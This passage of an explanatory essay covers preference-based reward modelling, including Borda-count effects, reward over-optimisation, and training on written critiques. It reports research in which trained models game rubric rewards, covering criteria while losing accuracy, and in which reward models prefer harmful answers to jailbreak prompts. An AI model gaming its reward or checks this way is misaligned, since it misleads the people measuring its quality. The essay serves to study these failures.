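| Strength of feeling | The rejected answer would have bored the reader, or would have helped her pay for university |
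| Acceptability | Both answers are good and A is better, or both are dangerous and A is slightly less so |

A single score doesn't show whether an answer is acceptable, because only the gap between two scores matters. A one-point gap may separate an excellent answer from a good one, or a harmful answer from a worse one.

Raters also give useful feedback when they can't choose between two answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, distinguish four verdicts on a pair: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Two plans for a self-driving car are incomparable if one is faster and the other is safer. Developers commonly discard such pairs, although they show where two goals conflict. Drago and colleagues work out the mathematics of learning from these pairs,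 with a separate value for each goal.

### When 60% of choices go to one answer

Suppose that a company collects many judgements of answers A and B, and 60% of them favour A. The raters may be wavering, so that each of them would pick A six times in ten. Or they may be divided, so that 60% of them always pick A and 40% always pick B. The score gap is the same:

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

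The company can give everyone A if people are wavering, because few will mind. But if people are divided, four in ten will get an answer they would always reject, and the company would do better to ask users which kind they want.

The company could find out by asking the same people twice. Wavering raters would repeat their choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while divided raters would always repeat it. The ten people who judged pairs of answers again after three days repeated their choice 68% of the time, so real raters are probably a mixture. But most InstructGPT pairs had only one rater, and public datasets often omit who made each choice. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that without those identities, infinitely many mixtures of people could have produced the same percentages. Collecting more anonymous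 labels would make the 60% more precise but wouldn't show which mixture produced it.

Training can then turn a modest majority into near-uniformity. If λ is the weight of the penalty for straying from the original model, the ideal result of training is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score/λ)

Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often. With λ = 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the ratio of A to B becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this result, but the calculation shows why a minority's preferred answer can almost disappear even though 40% of the labels supported it.

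### How a reward model counts votes

With three or more answers, a reward model can even rank the majority's favourite below another answer. Suppose that people ask for feedback on their poems, and a company compares three styles of reply. X is blunt, Y is tactful and Z is vague. Sixty per cent of raters rank them X, Y, Z, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. If the company compares all the pairs equally often, each reply wins these shares of its comparisons:

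| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (blunt) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Y (tactful) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Z (vague) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

X beats both Y and Z head to head, but Y gets the highest score. Training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. A reply with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the scores rank the replies by their total wins. The best-fitting scores put Y about 0.31 above X, and X about 1.24 above Z. They imply that X would beat Y in 42% of comparisons, when it actually wins 60%. No set of three scores can match all three percentages.

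Adding up wins in this way is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which a candidate earns a point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry training always orders answers by their Borda count when the labels depend on something that the reward model can't see, such as who the rater was. Their proof makes four assumptions:

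- There are unlimited comparisons.
- The developer draws the pairs uniformly at random from all the possible answers.
- The scoring function can give any answer any score.
- Training includes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best solution.

Developers don't meet these conditions exactly. They have limited data, the pairs come from what their current model tends to write, and a neural network gives similar answers similar scores. The theorem therefore describes what training tends towards, and the ranking depends on which pairs the developer collected. If nobody had compared Z with anything, X would have scored 0.41 above Y. Including Z changes which of the other two comes top, even though every rater prefers Y to Z.

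Y may well be the better choice. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of raters rank X last, so a company that wanted to avoid upsetting people could reasonably choose the Borda count. But the company should know that it has chosen a voting rule, and that a simple majority vote between X and Y would have picked X.

Raters can also manipulate the Borda count by voting tactically. If more than a third of the people who prefer X pretended that Y was the worst reply, Y's total would fall below 1.2 and X would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. Paid raters seldom care enough about the result to do this, but an organised group of users might.

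### Strong feelings and conflicting instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues use an imaginary chatbot that helps American students apply to college to show how a single score can miss how strongly people feel. The company asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and prefer other information, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

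Suppose 20% of students come from low-income families and each gains 20 points of benefit from hearing about a grant for low-income students, while the others each lose one point because it doesn't apply to them. The average student gains 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. Yet 80% of comparisons favour the answer that leaves the grant out, so a score fitted to these comparisons puts that answer ahead by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison records which answer someone preferred but not by how much.

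They also show that this does no harm when people's judgements vary only through random errors that follow the same pattern for every answer, because the scores then put the answers in the right order. This may be a fair description of tired raters choosing the clearer of two summaries, but not of the students, whose choices differ because their circumstances do.

Asking how strongly people feel would bring back the problem of harsh and generous markers. It would also give the most influence to people with the most extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues consider potentially dangerous.

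A single reward model can also hide a conflict between the instructions given to raters. For half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, raters chose the more helpful answer, and for the other half they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on everything. They then tested all three on jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. Each prompt was paired with one safe answer and one harmful answer.

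| Labels used for training | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on both sets often preferred harmful answers because they usually look more helpful than refusals, and the data included no record of which instruction each label was based on.

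To address this, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range suggests that raters were applying different standards. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, their best model scored the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of pairs, and agreement about helpfulness fell by two percentage points. They didn't train a chatbot with these reward models. Judging by the bottom of the range would also penalize any answer that divides people, including a good joke, so it suits questions of safety better than questions of taste.

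### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

A score that omits something can still be useful for choosing between two ordinary answers. The omission matters more in training, which pushes the model toward whatever earns the highest score, including answers unlike any that people judged. The answers improve up to a point, then get worse while the score continues to rise. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

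Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge answers at every stage of training would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project instead, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

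They then optimised answers against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score rose steadily, while the gold score rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues found formulas for the gold score R in terms of d, the square root of a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's:

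Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n with invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gain has disappeared. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

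The paper offers two explanations for the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The first is that a proxy makes random errors, so the answers it scores highest are partly the ones it happened to overrate. These errors make the gains smaller than they appear, but can't easily explain a fall in the gold score. The second is that answers get pushed outside the range the proxy learned from, which probably causes the fall. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a proxy may score very long answers highly even when the extra length adds nothing.

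Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold model's peak score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. But the gold model is a stand-in for people, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out the difference between what raters choose and what they want. Even a proxy that predicted raters' choices perfectly would repeat the mistake of the rater who doesn't know about the warfarin.

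Direct Preference Optimization and similar methods don't use a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that they also over-optimise, and that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fits their results well.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score a proxy could achieve grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, another gain as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would require about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fits the data almost as well and would require 150 million. Both figures are far outside the range the researchers tested, but even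 150 million paid labels would be too expensive to collect.

Aouad and colleagues also conclude that how far developers let a model move from its starting point should grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The pattern held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. They haven't yet tested it with human preferences, a weakness shared across the field. Even *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which examines what happens when developers collect new comparisons in each round, uses a large reward model in place of human raters.

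*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a proxy's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the best answers, because training concentrates on them. A reward model could therefore agree with raters on most ordinary pairs and still be a poor guide to training.

#### Written criteria don't solve the problem

Many developers now score answers with a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric shows separate qualities, but adding up the results combines them again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost points by meeting easier ones.

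Suppose the pharmacy writes a rubric for questions about painkillers. Asking about other medicines earns three points. Clear language, a friendly tone, a correct dose and the advice to take the medicine with food earn two points each. The answer the customer received, which didn't ask about other medicines, scores 8 out of 11. A clear, friendly reply that only asks what else she takes scores 7. If the pharmacy raises the question about other medicines to five points, the safer reply scores higher, 9 to 8. But if somebody later adds a two-point criterion for stating how many days she can take the medicine, the unsafe answer scores higher again, 10 to 9.

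*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found this kind of trade-off in training. As the total rubric score rose, scores for some qualities consistently fell, and models favoured the qualities with the most criteria.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, marking its answers. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions, using rubrics that doctors had written. GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, and the model was worse at step 600 than at step 240. Strictness alone can't explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions, because a judge that was simply stricter would have given lower scores throughout.

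Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by leaving out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut was rewarded every time. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak under ordinary training, compared with 16.4 to 18 points under this method.

A better judge would not be enough either, because it can score only the qualities listed in the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a rubric-trained model with the original, using strong AI judges to rate several qualities directly on seven-point scales. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, overall quality by 1.02 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model had learned to cover every item on the rubric at the expense of qualities the rubric left out.

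#### Fixing one fault can create another

When a model becomes long-winded, developers can subtract points for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small Llama model. The answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, though accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the length penalty, the same training caused neither problem. Length and confidence had both earned high scores, so when the researchers penalized length, training relied more on confidence.

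They explain that developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of existing answers. They prove that such a check can't distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. The new bias appears only in answers the model writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases and found that none reported the evidence needed to rule out such a shift, though some of the methods may still have worked. Developers can check for a shift by retraining the model and measuring several qualities of its new answers, not only the one they tried to fix.

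### The case for a single score

A defender of single scores can accept all these findings, attribute them to poor evidence, and argue that better evidence would give a better score. There are good reasons to want a single score.

One reason is that a person who chooses consistently already behaves as if she had a single score in mind. John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, proved this in the 1940s for choices between gambles. Gambles matter here because developers rarely know for certain how an answer will turn out. The theorem requires four conditions:

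- **Completeness.** Given any two options, she prefers one or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
- **Independence.** If she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a half chance of X to a half chance of Y when the other half brings the same result in both cases.
- **Continuity.** If she ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.

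If her preferences meet these conditions, we can give every outcome a number such that she always prefers the option with the higher average. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and that one more is needed if a system receives its reward step by step, as agents often do. For such a person, one number can combine accuracy, warmth and safety without loss because it reflects how she trades them off.

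Developers also have to decide whether a change made in training is an improvement. If a change makes answers safer but less friendly, a developer who accepts it has judged the added safety to be worth the lost friendliness, even if no one wrote down how much of one to give up for the other. A single score at least makes that trade-off explicit. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a proof that even rewards with several dimensions can't express every goal.

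The remaining reason is that every kind of feedback can contribute to the same score. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody presented the options. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it continue. Someone who demonstrates a task could have done it another way. Even a row of neatly arranged shoes by the door is evidence, because somebody could have left them in a heap. Jeon and colleagues assume that people usually choose the option with the higher reward but sometimes make mistakes:

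P(choice) = exp(c × reward of the choice) / sum of exp(c × reward) over all the options

Here c measures how reliable the person is. At c = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she always picks the best option. A developer can start with several possible reward functions and, after each piece of feedback, shift belief towards the ones that make that feedback more likely.

Suppose the pharmacy considers two reward functions equally plausible. The first rewards warm, direct answers, giving 2 to the answer the customer received and 0 to asking about her other medicines. The second rewards safety and reverses these numbers. A pharmacist with c = 1 blocks the direct answer. She would do this 88% of the time if the safety function were right and 12% of the time if the warmth function were right, so the pharmacy's belief in the safety function rises from 50% to 88%. The customer then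 gives the answer a thumbs-up. The pharmacy considers her less reliable than the pharmacist, with c = 0.25, so its belief in the safety function falls only to 82%.

This is a strong argument because it shows that a single score doesn't have to come from a single kind of feedback. The pharmacist's reason for blocking the answer can also help the pharmacy decide which reward functions to consider.

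### Where the defence stops working

The calculation goes wrong if customers all miss the same problem. With the same numbers, three more thumbs-up bring the pharmacy's belief in safety back to 50%, and a fifth thumbs-up makes warmth the likelier function. The formula counts these ratings as separate evidence, although all the customers made the same mistake for the same reason. A better model of the customers would solve this: if the pharmacy knows that they can judge warmth but not drug interactions, their ratings are no evidence of which function is right, and its belief stays at 88%. But it can't learn from the ratings that customers have this limitation. It needs a pharmacist, or some record of what happened to the customers afterwards.

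Disagreement is harder to deal with, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about one person's preferences. Suppose one person ranks three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, since X would have to score above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. A reward model would give all three answers the same score, as it would if nobody had any preference.

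A developer can still produce one score for a group by choosing a rule, such as the Borda count or the average benefit, but the theorem doesn't determine which rule to choose. Using the average benefit also requires the developer to decide how one student's grant compares with another's boredom, and that judgement can't be derived from comparison labels.

Individuals may also fail to meet the conditions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted completeness, and Drago and colleagues cite the economist Robert Aumann's argument that it can be irrational to force a choice on someone who has no preference. A patient who can't choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one may not find them equally good, since she might still be undecided if one became slightly better. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that anyone who claims a reward can express every goal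 has to rule out goals of this kind. A developer who treats "can't choose" as a tie will lose little for most chatbot answers, but more when an answer affects someone's health, faith or family.

The continuity assumption fails when people mean a rule to be absolute. Suppose a public panel decides that the pharmacy's assistant must always ask about other medicines before recommending a painkiller. The developer approximates the rule with a penalty of 1,000 points for each dangerous recommendation, and a quick answer earns one point more than a question. If one customer in 10,000 takes a medicine that interacts dangerously with the painkiller, the average penalty for not asking is only 0.1 points, so training favours the quick answer. A penalty large enough to prevent this would still fail for rarer dangers.

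The developer could score the behaviour instead of its result. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that any fixed way of behaving can be written as a reward, with +1 for each action that follows it and −1 for each that doesn't. That works if the reward measures nothing else. Once the developer adds points for friendliness and speed, enough of them can again outweigh the penalty for departing from that behaviour. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an alternative that ranks goals by priority, so that a lower goal counts only when the options tie on every higher one.

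Some defenders would say that the panel shouldn't want an absolute rule, since a pharmacy that tolerated no risk would never sell a painkiller. They may be right, but a reward model can't settle what the standard should be. If a company later changes which goal comes first, as OpenAI did between labelling InstructGPT's training data and evaluating the result, it can't work out from the old scores how its raters would have chosen under the new priority. If it has kept the raters' reasons and separate marks for each quality, it can recalculate some scores and ask people to judge the rest again.

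## Does written criticism teach a system more than a rating?

Developers can save raters' reasons for later or train on them directly. A comment on the pharmacy's ibuprofen answer such as "Ask what else she takes before you recommend anything" shows what to change, which a thumbs-down can't, and a language model can read it. How much the model learns depends on whether the comment is right and how the developer uses it in training.

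### What a critique contains

In a full critique, the reviewer identifies the fault, explains why it is a fault and describes how to fix it. For the ibuprofen answer, the reviewer would point to the advice to take the medicine, mention the danger of combining it with other medicines, and tell the assistant to ask about those first.

Most people supply only part of this. "It never asked what else I take," for example, leaves out the danger. *Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with feedback on particular parts of the system's reasoning. Users could mark an assumption as wrong, the information as incomplete or a consequence as missing. The proposal is untested, but it would help the pharmacy's staff tell a missing prescription list from a mistake about pharmacology.

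Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much each part of a critique adds. They took strong answers to 500 hard questions, mainly about software, maths and logic, and had a language model plant one error in each. For example, it changed a command to delete every user's account instead of only the inactive ones. The model also wrote three complaints about each error, ranging from simply saying the answer was wrong to explaining how to fix it. The researchers then asked a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) to improve the faulty answers.

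| What the model received with the faulty answer | Errors repaired by the large model | Errors repaired by the small model |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "This is wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

"This is wrong", which carries about as much information as a thumbs-down, raised the small model's repair rate by 10 points, while the full explanation raised it by 32. The large model gained less because it found most of the errors by itself, so explanations help most with mistakes that a model can't find alone. The complaints were unusually good, though, because their writer had planted the errors. The models also had the complaint in their input as they wrote and weren't retrained, so the table doesn't show what they would have retained.

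### Finding the step that went wrong

A rating is least informative when an AI agent has done a long piece of work. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a May 2026 post about a new version of its coding agent, notes that a single task can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets the message "Tool not found", and then makes hundreds of valid tool calls and finishes the job, the mistake hardly affects its final reward.

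Suppose agents succeed 60% of the time without this mistake and 58% of the time with it. A developer who saw only the final results would need about 4,800 attempts of each kind for that gap to be twice the size that chance alone typically produces. Someone reading the transcripts could spot the mistake in a single attempt that contained it.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, show why the usual training can't do the same. In a common method, the model attempts a task several times, and training adjusts the tokens of each attempt by

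adjustment = reward of this attempt − average reward of all the attempts

If one attempt in four succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, every token in the successful attempt gets +0.75 and every token in the failed ones gets −0.25. Training therefore discourages the correct steps of a failed attempt as strongly as the mistake that caused the failure. Over many attempts these misplaced adjustments tend to cancel out, but slowly. If all four attempts fail, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing, even if one of them failed because of a single wrong character.

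Computers often produce the information that a rating leaves out. When a program fails, the error message may show that it divided by zero on line 73. For faults that no program detects, such as a confusing explanation, a person or another model has to identify where the fault is.

### Training on a rewritten answer

The simplest way to train on a critique is to use it to produce a better answer:

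1. The developer collects a request, the faulty answer and the criticism.
2. A model, often a stronger one, reads all three and writes a new answer.
3. Training teaches the deployed model to give the new answer when it sees only the request.

The model doesn't see the criticism in step 3, so it has to learn to avoid the fault without a reminder. The pharmacy's rewrite would begin by asking what else the customer takes, and the model would learn to begin that way too.

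When a model rewrites an answer in response to written criticism, a person can check the rewrite before it is used for training. But training teaches the deployed model to imitate the whole rewrite, including changes the critic didn't request. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, warn that models tend to edit too much when they rewrite. A model that corrects one fact may also reorganise the answer or alter its style, and the deployed model then learns those changes too.

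### Inserting the correction where the error happened

Self-distillation avoids the rewrite. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to imitate the word choices of a stronger teacher. In self-distillation the same model plays both parts, and the teacher differs from the student only in having read the critique. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* describes the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

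1. The model answers a request.
2. A person, another model or an automatic check supplies a critique.
3. The program gives the critique to the same model and calculates how likely that model would now be to choose each token of its original answer.
4. It compares these probabilities with those of the model that hasn't read the critique.
5. Training moves the model without the critique towards the probabilities of the model with it.

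For each token of the original answer, the signal is

adjustment = ln(probability with the critique / probability without it)

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The assistant says yes and adds that water is wet, and the user objects that she asked for only yes or no. Training adjusts each word or punctuation mark according to how much the objection changes its probability. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 both before and after reading the objection. The adjustment is ln(0.9/0.9) = 0, so training doesn't change that word. If the probability of the comma that opens the unnecessary explanation falls from 0.6 to 0.06, the adjustment is ln(0.06/0.6) ≈ −2.3, so the model learns to stop before it. A low rating for the whole reply would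 have discouraged the "yes" as well.

Hübotter and colleagues compared self-distillation with an improved version of the score-only method on competitive programming problems. The self-distilled model solved 48.8% of the problems, against 41.2% for the other model, and needed a quarter as many attempts to reach 41.2%. But the feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, which are more reliable than people's comments. Self-distillation also did better on average (70.2% against 66.6%) on science and tool-use tasks that returned only a score, where the researchers used the model's own successful attempts as feedback. Some of the benefit therefore comes from correcting individual tokens, even without written criticism.

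Cursor applies the idea to a single point in a long task. When the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools. The hint makes the wrong tool less likely and a valid one more likely, and training moves the agent towards those probabilities for that turn only. The agent still receives its ordinary reward for the whole task. Cursor also used hints to improve coding style and the way the agent communicates, separately from its training on users' live reactions. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version and didn't report the effect of the hints separately, so outsiders can't tell how much they contributed.

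The critique also has to be about something the model could have known when it answered. Suppose the pharmacy's customer writes back, "But I take warfarin!" Given that message, the model would tell her not to take ibuprofen. But training then removes the message, and her original question doesn't mention warfarin, so the model would learn to refuse ibuprofen to people with sore knees in general. A critique such as "You should have asked what else I take" would move the model towards asking every customer that question.

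Many experiments avoid such difficulties by having a model write the feedback. *MulFeRL* (2026), for instance, used GPT-4o. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that developers can control the structure of feedback from another model, but not the structure of remarks that users type during a conversation.

### Do users' own corrections improve a model?

Liu and colleagues tested the rewriting method on real complaints. They left out praise, which users had often given for answers that complied with improper requests. For each complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer, using either the complaint and the original request or the request alone. The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 answers of one kind or the other. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote both kinds, so any difference in the results comes from the complaint.

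They also trained models only on whether users reacted positively or negatively, by encouraging answers that people had praised and discouraging those they had complained about. This is close to training on thumbs ratings. The table gives the results for conversations from WildChat. The short questions come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions, and the complex ones come from WildBench, a collection of real users' requests. GPT-4 scored the answers, and higher scores are better.

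| Training | Short questions: Vicuna | Short questions: Mistral | Complex requests: Vicuna | Complex requests: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise or complaint only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers that ignore the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped both models on short questions and hurt both on complex requests. With conversations from the chatbot-comparison website, it again hurt on complex requests, and it helped only Vicuna on short questions. Liu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that users had stated the complex requests clearly, so a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may have followed the instructions less closely. The comparison with praise and complaints is unfair to ratings, because only the rewriting methods had help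 from GPT-4o-mini.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that complaints contain useful information and that the scoring hides it. Besides the planted errors, they collected 1,000 complaints from real conversations, leaving out those that reflected only one user's wishes. The large model resolved the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it, while the small model went from 26% to 53%.

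The researchers then showed an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the request and the two rewrites, but not the complaint. Like the reward model Liu and colleagues used, it usually preferred the rewrite that had ignored the complaint. That could be reasonable when both rewrites solve the problem, so the researchers narrowed the comparison to pairs where only the rewrite that used the complaint had solved it. The judge chose the successful rewrite in 34% of the large model's pairs and 54% of the small model's. On the planted errors, it did so in about 55% and 81%, respectively.

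When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in a planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. Comparing two rewrites was harder, because they differ in many ways at once and the judge tended to favour improvements in style. The judge also had trouble with the same errors as the models it judged. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's rewrites, it chose the repaired answer 88% of the time for errors the small model could fix unaided, but only 72% of the time for errors the small model could fix only after being told what was wrong. A model judge is therefore less likely to recognise a repair when the error is one that most needs human criticism.

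The figures for real complaints are much weaker evidence than those for planted errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged whether each rewrite had resolved the problem, and the researchers checked a sample of these verdicts by hand. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.81 for planted errors and 0.24 for real complaints. If a person and the judge each called 70% of rewrites successful, they would agree 58% of the time by chance, 68% at a kappa of 0.24, and 92% at a kappa of 0.81.

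The test also favours the rewrite that used the complaint, because it measures whether the new answer addressed what the user said. An answer that followed a user's mistake could therefore count as a success. The same verdicts determined which rewrite should have won in the 34% and 54% comparisons, so the judge may sometimes have been right to choose the other one.

The experiment with planted errors gives good reason to doubt an LLM judge's scores for rewrites. GPT-4 scored Liu and colleagues' models, and it may have missed real repairs on the complex requests. But it gave complaint-based training higher scores on most of the short questions, and a general failure to detect repairs doesn't explain that. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so their work can't show that the losses on complex requests weren't real.

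Kleine Buening and colleagues provide evidence that depends less on LLM judges. They used self-distillation to train four small models on about 50,000 follow-up messages from 14,000 real conversations. All four improved by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points on IFEval, in which a program checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit. The smallest model lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding questions. Follow-up messages unrelated to the previous answer produced almost no adjustment, so the method ignores much of the noise in ordinary chats. Training on users' words can therefore improve a model slightly, but the researchers didn't test whether it works better than training only on whether the same users reacted positively or negatively.

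### Vague complaints, polite thanks and personal taste

Writing criticism takes more effort than clicking a thumb, and few of the users Sharma and colleagues interviewed bothered to write a careful correction. Those who do often leave out what a developer needs. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether feedback was relevant, specific, actionable and helpful for diagnosing the fault. In a set of real conversations selected because they contained feedback, 50.4% of tasks drew a comment that met all four conditions, compared with 97.0% when a model played the users. The gap barely changed after the researchers matched the kinds of task. Experiments with simulated users are therefore likely to overstate what a company can learn from its real customers.

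A clear and accurate comment may still apply only to the person who wrote it, like the vegan pasta that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found. Li and colleagues separate such comments from general corrections with a simple test. They take all the answers that would fully meet the original request and ask how many of them have the property that the user wants:

- If all of them have it, the comment is a **fix**, and the model should learn it as default behaviour.
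- If only some do, it is an optional **refinement**, which belongs only where the circumstances call for it.
- If the comment is unclear, contradictory or about something else, the model should learn nothing from it.

In Li and colleagues' example, a user corrects a fact (a fix), asks for a comparison with a kitchen (a refinement) and then requests an unrelated poem, which is unusable as feedback on the original answer. In the real conversations, 19.4% of the separate points were fixes, 42.9% were refinements and 37.7% were unusable. A developer who trained on everything would mostly be teaching the model individual users' preferences or nothing coherent.

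The researchers trained one add-on to the model on the fixes and another on the refinements. The second add-on processes each answer and determines whether to leave it alone. When they used a single add-on for both kinds of comment, one model's IFEval score was 67.6% instead of 69.7%, which suggests that separating them helps modestly. A model sorted the comments, and in some cases the sorting determines what counts as an acceptable answer. For example, "Ask what else I take" is a fix only if every acceptable answer about painkillers must include that question, which the pharmacy has to decide.

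Users' politeness can be more damaging than their vagueness. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), very small language models shopped in a simulated online store by day and trained each night on the attempts judged successful. The models started with a score of 13 out of 100, and those trained on attempts that had really succeeded rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there. In other runs, a separate program judged success from the customers' words, and one version mistook messages such as "thank you so much for trying" for approval. After a single night of training on one to three failures mislabeled this way, three of the five models learned to stop buying anything, scored between 0 and 3, and never recovered.

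Kongsilp then made the program check whether a message was a clear verdict on the result before scoring it. Four of five models were at 53 to 60 after two weeks, but they had little feedback to learn from and had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Kongsilp wrote the simulated shoppers' behaviour, and larger models might be harder to ruin, so the exact numbers matter less than how few misread messages it took to ruin these models. This program also reduced each message to a score, so the experiment shows the danger of converting words into ratings rather than of training on the words themselves.

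Reading customers' reactions more accurately doesn't help when the customers don't know what happened. In another of Kongsilp's experiments, simulated customers asked an agent to change bookings and orders but couldn't see whether it had done so. The program read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

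## When is expert judgement needed, and how reliable is it?

The pharmacy's customer didn't know that warfarin mattered to the answer about her knee until a friend warned her. Before then, even a long, careful comment from her might not have mentioned it. Developers need experts to find faults like this one that users lack the knowledge to see.

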